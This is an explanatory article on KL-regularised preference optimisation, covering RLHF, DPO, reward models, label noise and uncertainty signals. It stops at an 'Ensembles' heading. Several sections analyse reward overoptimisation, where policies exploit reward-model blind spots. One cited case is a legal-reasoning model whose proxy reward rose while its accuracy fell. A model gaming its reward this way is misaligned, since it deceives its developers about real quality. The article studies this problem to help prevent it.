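# Using Confidence and Uncertainty in KL-Regularised Preference Optimisation

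## What is KL-regularised preference optimisation, and whose confidence can enter it?

KL-regularised preference optimisation is a family of methods for tuning a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Training increases a reward that stands in for those judgements and penalises the model for moving away from its starting version. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the original ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one of several training stages, alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Most RLHF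 implementations in 2026 still use the KL penalty.

The reward is an estimate learned from a sample of labelled responses. Annotators sometimes get the labels wrong, and the sample leaves out most of the responses a model could give. Confidence and uncertainty signals are meant to show where the estimate is weak, so that developers can make training rely on it less there. These signals can measure the confidence of the reward model, the labeller or the language model itself.

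The *policy*, written π, is the language model being trained. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the starting model.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

Preference optimisation learns from preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. For example, the prompt might ask for an explanation of inflation for a ten-year-old. One response talks about the price of sweets, the other about the money supply, and an annotator (a person or another AI model) picks the first. Such comparisons are popular because they are cheap to collect. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements are often easier to collect than good answers written by experts.

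A pair records which response won and nothing about by how much. To get from wins to scores, most work relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

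The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the probability, and later arguments rely heavily on this fact.

A *reward model* is a model trained on such pairs to give any response a score. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Writing y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, training minimises

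$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs. If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss on that pair is 0.13. If it has them the wrong way round by 2 points, the loss is 2.13.

### The objective and the policy that maximises it

With the reward model in hand, the second stage of the pipeline changes the policy. The objective is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence:

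$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y|x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

The larger the coefficient β, the more heavily the objective penalises the policy for moving away from where it began. A small β leaves the policy freer to change in ways that increase reward.

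Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of response on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate the second reason with a policy that only maximises a safety reward, which would tend to refuse every request. The first reason holds only up to a point, because training with the penalty can still lead to overoptimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

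Two algorithms are commonly used for this optimisation. One is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses from the current policy. A second network, the value function, predicts the outcome, and PPO makes each token (a word or piece of a word) more likely if the actual outcome is better than predicted and less likely if it is worse. PPO clips the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one to a narrow band around 1, so moving the probability beyond that band in the rewarded direction does not improve the training objective.

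DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does not use a value function. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the value network as typically as large as the policy. To calculate each response's credit, GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

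The objective has an exact solution, which takes a few lines to derive. Put both terms under one expectation, divide by β and flip the sign, so that the task becomes to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y|x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x) - r(x,y)/\beta\big]$$

for each prompt. Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling so that the total is 1:

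$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In these terms, the quantity to minimise is KL(π‖π\*) − log Z(x). Only the KL term depends on π, and it is never negative and equals zero only when π = π\*. So the best policy is π\*, which is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

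A small example shows how much β matters. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, which the reference policy finds equally likely, and their rewards are 1 and 0. At β = 1 the weights are 0.5 × e ≈ 1.36 and 0.5, so the optimal policy answers A 73% of the time and B 27%. Its expected reward is 0.73 and its KL penalty is 0.11, for a total of 0.62. Staying at fifty-fifty would score 0.50. Always answering A would score only 0.31, because a KL penalty of 0.69 is subtracted from its reward of 1.

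Dividing by β = 0.1 multiplies the reward difference by ten. A's weight is now e¹⁰, about 22,000 times B's, and the optimal policy answers A 99.995% of the time.

The 73% at β = 1 matches the Bradley–Terry probability for a score difference of 1. This is because β = 1 makes the policy produce the two responses in the proportion in which people prefer them, when the reference policy gives both equal probability. At a much lower β, the policy almost never produces a response that 27% of comparisons would favour. Lowering β also magnifies errors in the reward. If the reward model overstates A's advantage over B by 0.5, the error multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.6 at β = 1 and by 148 at β = 0.1.

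### DPO: the same objective without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same optimum from the preference pairs alone. Developers have used it or its variants in many well-known open models, including Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3. The trick is to run the solution above backwards. Instead of asking which policy is best for a given reward, ask which reward would make a given policy the best one. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

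$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward part is Z(x), a sum over every response the model could possibly give. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ responses of only ten tokens, so direct computation is out of the question. But Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the response. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, and β log Z(x) therefore appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels. (Responses to two different prompts would not allow this.)

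What remains is a preference probability in terms of the policy and the reference policy alone. Put the trainable policy π_θ in place of π\*, ask for the labels to be as likely as possible, and the result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The quantity r̂ is the *implicit reward*. It is positive if the response is more likely under the policy than under the reference, and negative if it is less likely. The *margin* m is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

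In theory, DPO and the two-stage pipeline aim at the same policy. But DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, often written by other models, and Xiong and colleagues show that the guarantee then holds only if the data cover the whole space of prompts and responses evenly, which no real data set does. The loss also constrains only the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Lambert describes the usual pattern, in which both responses lose probability and the rejected one loses more. The lost probability may go to responses that appear in no pair.

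For confidence signals, the important thing about DPO is how hard it pushes on each pair. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m), so the gradient on one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\;\nabla_\theta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_c|x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_r|x)\big]$$

A training step along the bracket's gradient raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one, and σ(−m) sets how strongly. (An appendix to the original paper prints this weight with its sign reversed; the version in the main text is right.)

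At the first step the policy still equals the reference policy, so every margin is 0 and every pair gets a weight of 0.5, whether its label was obvious or could have gone either way. The weights then spread out as the policy changes. A pair with a margin of +4 has a weight of 0.02 and barely affects training, while a pair with a margin of −4, which the policy ranks against its label, has a weight of 0.98.

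This weighting is sensible when the labels are right, because it directs updates to the pairs that the policy has yet to learn. But if the policy ranks two responses correctly and the label reverses them, the margin is negative and the mislabelled pair gets close to the maximum weight. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, argue from this that DPO is especially sensitive to mislabelled pairs, and that ambiguous pairs can also draw strong updates once the policy has overfitted. Removing the weight does not solve the problem, because Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without it. Identifying which pairs should get a large weight requires extra information that DPO's loss does not provide.

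### Three things to be confident about

*Reward uncertainty* is an estimate of how far a reward model's score for a given response may be wrong. A standard reward model outputs only the score, without this estimate. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the ten gave different scores to the same response. A developer who trains only one such model sees a single score for each response and cannot tell how much it would vary if the model were trained again.

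A Bradley–Terry probability does not show how uncertain the reward model's scores are. A probability of 50% can mean that two responses are known to be equally good, or that the quality of both is unknown. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, separates these cases by giving each score an interval and calculating the lowest and highest preference probabilities consistent with those intervals. Suppose both responses score 0, so the predicted probability is 50%. If each score is accurate to within 0.1, the probability lies between 45% and 55%. If each is accurate only to within 2, it lies anywhere between 2% and 98%.

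*Label confidence* is the estimated probability that a pair's preference label is correct, and it involves no reward score. It can come from a vote among several annotators, an annotator's rating of how much better the winner was, or an AI labeller that outputs a probability along with its choice. It guards against *label noise*, meaning labels that are mistaken or that other annotators would reverse. A reward model's score for an odd response can be quite uncertain even when nobody would dispute the pair's label, for instance when the rejected response is in the wrong language.

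*Policy confidence* is how much probability the policy puts on its own tokens or answer. It is available for every token and takes almost no extra compute, since the model already calculates these probabilities. One summary of it is entropy, which is low when the probability sits on a few options and high when it is spread over many. Houliston and colleagues cite Active-DPO, a method that uses this entropy to pick which preference pairs to train on.

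Policy confidence, though, need not reflect any annotator's judgement, and it is weak evidence of quality. A language model learns common misconceptions from human text and can be very sure of them. Tuning distorts its confidence further. In the two-response example, the policy ended up 99.995% sure of A when only the strength of the KL penalty had changed.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

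*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) surveys an older distinction that underlies these signals. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data would reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is inherent in the thing being predicted, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. A reward model trained without any legal contracts has epistemic uncertainty about them. If half of all readers like jokes in a medical answer and half do not, the uncertainty about the next reader is aleatoric, however many readers have already given their preference.

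For use in reinforcement learning, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures epistemic uncertainty as the disagreement among several networks that estimate the value of the same action, and aleatoric uncertainty as the disagreement among several annotators. The method assumes that a function of the two bounds the error in the reward. This assumption fails wherever the networks and annotators all agree on a wrong value.

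Epistemic uncertainty is a reason to collect more labels, or to keep the policy out of the uncertain region until they are collected. If the uncertainty is aleatoric, extra labels mostly confirm that preferences are split, so it is sensible to let each pair influence the policy less.

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues that what counts as reducible depends on what one counts as knowledge, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and finds the two-way split contradictory. In preference data, for example, a fifty-fifty vote looks irreducible when the reward model is given only the text. Some of the reward models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book,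 also take information about the annotator as input, which makes part of the "noise" predictable. The distinction is still useful in tuning for judging whether more labels would help in a given case.

### Calibration

None of these signals is much use unless it is *calibrated*, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the prediction is right. Among all the pairs where a model gives the first response an 80% chance of winning, for example, the first response should win about 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. Suppose a reward model makes 600 predictions at 90% and is right on 80% of them, and makes 400 at 60% and is right on 60%. Its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10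 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

A model can be well calibrated without being accurate. If the order of the two responses is shuffled, a model that predicts 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. A calibrated preference probability also doesn't guarantee a sound interval around the score, so *RewardUQ* tests the bounds separately and counts an error whenever the observed frequency falls outside them.

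Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, list calibration as one of the preconditions for using reward uncertainty, since a penalty helps only if it is large where the reward model is actually unreliable. They trace part of the calibration problem to the labels, because a pair on which 51% of annotators would prefer one response gets the same label as a pair on which 99% would. They attribute this to the Bradley–Terry loss and recommend the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. The loss seems less responsible than the practice of storing only the winner of each pair, which discards the level of agreement. If given fractional labels, the Bradley–Terry loss is also smallest at the true probability.

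### Where each signal can enter

Where a signal can enter depends on what it applies to. Reward uncertainty applies to a single response, so it can enter wherever that response's reward appears. Label confidence applies to a pair, so it can change the pair's margin or how much the pair contributes to the loss. Policy confidence can be measured for single tokens, which matters because GRPO in its usual form gives every token of a response the same credit, and DPO's weight σ(−m) also covers the whole response. In the table, a *blind spot* is a kind of response that the reward model scores wrongly because its training data did not cover it.

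| Signal | Where it enters | Fault it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward uncertainty | Penalty: subtract a multiple of it from the reward | Blind spots that the policy would learn to exploit |
| Reward uncertainty | Margin: shift the DPO margin by the difference in uncertainty between the two responses | Strong updates towards a chosen response of doubtful value |
| Label confidence | Margin: demand a wider gap where the preference is clearer | Clear and marginal preferences that count alike |
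| Label confidence | Pair weight: shrink the loss on doubtful pairs | Label noise |
| Policy confidence | Reward: pay the policy for answers it is sure of | No labels or reward model to learn from |
| Policy confidence | Token weight: scale each token's part of the update | One score spread evenly over every token |

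## Why does a KL penalty not protect against a faulty reward model?

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, but the learned reward determines the direction. That reward can be wrong because annotators mislabel some pairs or because the reward model has blind spots. Label noise mostly weakens the reward, unless the mistakes follow a pattern or there are few labels. Blind spots are more dangerous because optimisation favours responses whose scores are too high.

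### How often annotators disagree

Two people who compare the same pair of responses agree roughly three times in four. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed with each other on 72% of the summary pairs in the training data. The researchers running the project agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and reached 95% only when they discussed the pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports 73% agreement among the labellers who produced its training data and 77% among a separate group.

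Experts also disagree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, to compare long research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all the experts who judged a pair agreed on only 57.8% of the 5,651 comparisons. The pairs were hard to judge because the team had already filtered out the weaker reports.

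Some data sets have much higher agreement. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% among people and above 90% among language-model annotators, though models can agree because they share the same biases. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Data cleaning can account for a good part of such high agreement. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier data set in the same series, kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality assurance. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) restored the high-disagreement samples that the public release leaves out and measured 0.389 for preferences.

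The rate at which annotators disagree differs from the rate at which they make errors. Suppose each annotator independently reverses the correct label with probability ε. Two annotators then agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − ε)² + ε². Agreement of 72% corresponds to an ε of about 17%, and an ε of 25% would lower agreement to 62.5%. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) therefore chose a rather harsh test in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* when they flipped 25% of their labels to imitate a disagreement rate of around 25%.

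Direct estimates of label noise vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 1.4% of labels are noisy in PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, three public preference data sets. If 48% of labels really were flipped at random, even a perfect reward model would match only 52% of them, and the data would be almost worthless. The estimates depend on the method used to flag noisy labels, so they are more reliable for ranking the data sets by noise than for giving exact rates.

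### What random flips do to the reward

Random flips pull every preference towards fifty-fifty. If a fraction p of annotators would prefer the first response, and each label flips with probability ε, the first response wins with probability

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

With ε = 0.25, a true preference of 90% appears in the data as 70%. Under Bradley–Terry, a preference probability p corresponds to a reward gap of log(p/(1 − p)), so the fitted gap shrinks from 2.20 to 0.85, but the better response still has the higher reward.

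| True preference | Preference in the data, 25% flipped | True reward gap | Fitted reward gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 55% | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 70% | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| 99% | 74.5% | 4.60 | 1.07 |

No gap changes sign as long as ε is below one half. The optimal policy depends on the reward only through r/β, so halving every gap would have the same effect as doubling β: the policy would move less, in the right direction. The shrinkage isn't even, though. It halves the weakest preference in the table and divides the strongest by more than four, so a near-unanimous preference ends up looking only a little stronger than a 90% one. (If ε is known, a noise-corrected loss can undo this.)

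This result assumes plenty of data. Suppose each label has a 90% chance of favouring the better response. The majority of five labels is then wrong less than 1% of the time, but this rises to 16% if each label has a 25% chance of being flipped. Identifying the better response with the same confidence then takes about nine times as many labels. A reward model helps by pooling information across similar pairs, but there may be only a few such pairs for a rare kind of response.

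Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how much label noise matters in practice. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of annotators to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained much smaller reward models on the labels. In the noisy version, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. With and without noise, the best true reward that selection could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though the fit was a little looser with noise. The noise came from the Bradley–Terry model, which flips close pairs often and clear pairs rarely, so it was milder than flipping every pair at the same rate.

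### Errors that more labels do not remove

Annotators make more mistakes on some examples than on others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* describes preference noise as dependent on the example, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. On some kinds of pair, more than half of the labels can be flipped, and the reward model then learns the wrong order. Suppose 90% of careful readers would prefer a correct technical answer to a fluent wrong one, but hurried annotators flip the careful reader's choice 70% of the time, whichever answer it favours. The correct answer then wins only 34% of comparisons, and the fitted reward gap between the correct and wrong answers is −0.66 instead of +2.20. More labels from the same annotators would only make the reward model more confident in the wrong order.

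Much of what looks like noise in preference labels is disagreement between annotators rather than error. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators held opposing preferences on 39% of the pairs in the MultiPref data set and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then sorted samples of these pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Differences over length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in the responses contributed to only 14% and 24%, respectively. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also argues that some annotators answer without having any preference, so there is no correct label for extra votes to recover.

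Standard reward models do not reflect these disagreements between annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained some models on majority labels and others on every individual label. With both kinds, the difference in reward between two responses was about as large when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. The policy therefore gains about as much from a response that only some annotators prefer as from one they all prefer. A KL penalty limits how far the policy shifts towards the disputed response, but it limits shifts towards responses everyone prefers just as much.

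### Why optimisation favours overscored responses

Optimisation raises the probability of whichever responses score highest, and a response can score highly because it is good or because its score is too high. Similarly, if an employer hires the applicant with the best test result out of a thousand, that person is probably able but probably also had a lucky day. Blind spots are therefore a bigger problem than they would be if the policy only produced typical responses.

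The larger the reward model's errors, the less of the apparent gain is real. If true quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a response that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. The reward model therefore overstates the gain, but this can't make the policy worse, since a higher score still means higher expected quality. The policy gets worse only if the errors are concentrated on bad or mediocre responses, which can happen when the reward model has a blind spot.

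Suppose β = 1 and the reference policy gives one response a probability of 0.001. Every response has a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores them all correctly except this one, which it scores 8. The optimal policy weights each response by its reference probability times exp(r/β), so this response gets a weight of 0.001 × e⁸ ≈ 2.98 and all the others together get 0.999. Its probability therefore rises from 0.1% to 2.98/3.98, or about 75%, although it is no better than the other responses.

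The KL penalty was active throughout. The new policy incurs a KL cost of 4.6, but its learned reward is 6.0, so it beats the reference policy by 1.4 on the training objective. The underlying trouble is that the benefit of an overscored response grows in proportion to the error, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the response's rarity. To take over half the policy, the error has to exceed β log(1/p), roughly, where p is the reference probability. At β = 1 that is 6.9 for a one-in-a-thousand response and 13.8 for a one-in-a-million response. At β = 0.1, the thresholds are only 0.69 and 1.38. (A chi-squared penalty, one proposed alternative, grows with the probability ratio itself and so resists such jumps more strongly.)

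In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured a reward model's accuracy on responses that its training data did not support. They sorted the responses a policy produced during training, counting a response as unsupported if it contained a token that the reward model's training data would not support in that context. They then compared each response with one from the initial model, using a stronger reward model as the judge. The reward model being tested agreed with the judge 75.9% of the time for supported responses and 58.1% for unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported responses grew during training, so the policy increasingly relied on the reward model's less accurate scores.

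### The gold-reward experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first carefully measured overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Using human judgements would have taken a huge number of labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

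They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score R followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Both curves rise, peak and fall. For best-of-n, the peak comes at d = a/2b, and the gain is gone once the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the decline is slower, and the gain disappears when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The team fitted the best-of-n curve on values of n up to 1,000, and it still held for values up to 60,000.

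Larger proxies and more data made the decline gentler. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. A larger policy did not overoptimise more. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but left the gold score unchanged. The penalty therefore had much the same effect as ending training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings, but Coste and colleagues' findings are compatible with it. With noisy labels and a single reward model, they found that only a large KL penalty prevented overoptimisation, and it significantly reduced performance.

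The experiments also show that the same KL divergence can reflect different amounts of optimisation. PPO reached the same gold score as best-of-n only at a much higher KL divergence. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially and add little KL.

### Does it still happen?

These were GPT-3-era models, and the gold labels contained no noise. More recent experiments show the same pattern. *GRAM* (2025) trained policies with PPO against several reward models. With the baseline reward models, the oracle score, which stands in for true quality, fell early while the proxy score kept rising. The paper's own reward model reduced the problem, so better reward models do help.

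*Better Call Reward* (2026) used GRPO to train a model on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. Eighty-four questions is a small test, but the final comparison on 320 examples leaves little doubt that the model got worse, since 141 answers went from right to wrong and 4 went from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and more legal jargon. If the logged KL is an average per token, as is common in GRPO code, a 300-token answer would have a total KL of about 2, which is still modest for such a large drop in accuracy.

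Aouad and colleagues offer a theory of how large the KL budget should be. For M comparisons, a KL budget K, and normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2qM)\}}$$

where q is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond K ≈ log(1 + 2qM), the bound stops rising, because the data contain too little information to justify a larger move. The logarithm makes progress slow: with q = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only 37%. Their experiments, which used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses and did not train a policy, fitted the predicted growth closely. The result gives a sensible overall budget for a data set, but within that budget the policy can still spend its KL on a blind spot.

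### DPO-type methods overoptimise too

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods that apply different loss functions to the margin, IPO (squared loss) and SLiC (hinge loss). They ran each method at seven values of β and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries against human ones.

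With all three methods, the win rate rose and then dropped as β fell and the policies moved further from the reference. At lower values of β, the best model often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well.

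A developer would get little warning from the usual training statistics. With DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs was much related to the win rate. The problem remained after correcting for length, so the models were exploiting more than a preference for long answers.

Part of the explanation is that preference pairs leave much of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and the data contain two labels: one prefers the first response to the second, and the other prefers the second to the first. The DPO loss is smallest when these two responses have equal probability. A policy that gives them 50% each minimises the loss, but so does one that gives them 1% each and puts 98% on the third response, which no annotator has judged.

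The full KL-regularised objective would distinguish these two policies, because the KL divergence covers every response. In a small simulated task with a single preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved probability onto sequences outside the data.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, for one class of reward errors, no KL penalty is strict enough to solve the problem, even in reinforcement learning, where the penalty covers everything the policy produces. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

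They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. What matters is how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

The theorem states that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with an arbitrarily high expected reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy that close to the reference can't gain much real quality, so in the limit these policies are no better than the reference and all their extra reward is error.

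The proof makes extreme scores slightly more common. It raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to 10/t, and leaves relative probabilities unchanged among outputs that score above t and among the rest. The average reward then rises by about 10 or more, however high the threshold. The table gives the resulting KL divergence for two distributions of the reward U, a heavy-tailed one with P(U > t) = 1/t³ and a light-tailed one with P(U > t) = e^(−t).

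| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The KL divergence vanishes as the threshold rises if the scores have a heavy tail. With a light tail, extreme scores are so rare under the reference policy that the divergence stays near 10. The formula for the optimal policy also fails in the heavy-tailed case, because its normalising sum Z(x) is infinite for every β.

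The theorem proves only that such policies exist, and training may never reach one. Real models also have a finite number of possible responses, so their rewards have a maximum and can be only approximately heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophe, although clipping a reward can introduce its own errors when the true stakes have no natural limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using two open models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, which is light-tailed. Scores of random token sequences were light-tailed for the smaller model and ambiguous for the larger. The team also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by 13.35 and the average reward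 by only about 0.02. These results are decent evidence against catastrophic Goodhart, but only for these two models. The search was also far from exhaustive, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

Light tails are not enough for safety, however. By the paper's positive theorem, true quality grows without limit as β falls towards zero if quality is unbounded and if error and quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other. Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate independence, which would explain why Gao's team saw quality fall.

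An example of theirs shows how much this assumption matters. Let true quality be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the score be exact for responses with quality above 1 or below −1, and let the ones in between have a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet the very highest scores nearly all belong to middling responses with large errors, because excellent responses get only the score they deserve. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore brings average quality to 1 and no further. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but among the middling responses the better ones are still more likely to pass a high threshold.)

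### Distance from the reference is not the chance of error

The KL penalty on a response depends only on the response's probability under the policy and under the reference policy. Neither probability indicates whether the reward model is right. An unusual response may be better than anything the reference policy normally writes, and the reward model may have been trained on thousands of similar ones. The reward model may also be wrong about a fairly ordinary response.

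Suppose two responses each have a reference probability of 0.001 and a learned score of 8, but the first has a true reward of 8 and the second has a true reward of 0. All other responses have a learned score and true reward of 0. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives each of the two responses a probability of 43%. Raising β to 2 cuts both to 5%. The optimal policy makes the two responses equally likely at every β, because they have the same reference probability and learned score.

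An estimate of reward uncertainty could help distinguish the good response from the bad one. If the reward model's training data covered the good response well and the bad one hardly at all, an uncertainty penalty of 8 on the bad response would lower its score to 0. At β = 1, the policy would then give the good response a probability of 75% and the bad one 0.03%.

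## How is a reward model's uncertainty measured, and does it reveal the model's errors?

The last layer of a standard reward model takes the features z, a long list of numbers that the language model computes from the prompt and response, multiplies them by learned weights θ and adds up the results:

$$r(x,y) = \theta^\top z(x,y)$$

A reward model scores every response, even one in a language that appears in no preference pair. It calculates the score in the same way no matter how many training pairs influenced the weights involved. Many different sets of weights order the training pairs about equally well but give different scores to unfamiliar responses. Most estimators of reward uncertainty measure these differences, either by training several reward models or by calculating how tightly the data constrain the weights of one.

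### Ensembles

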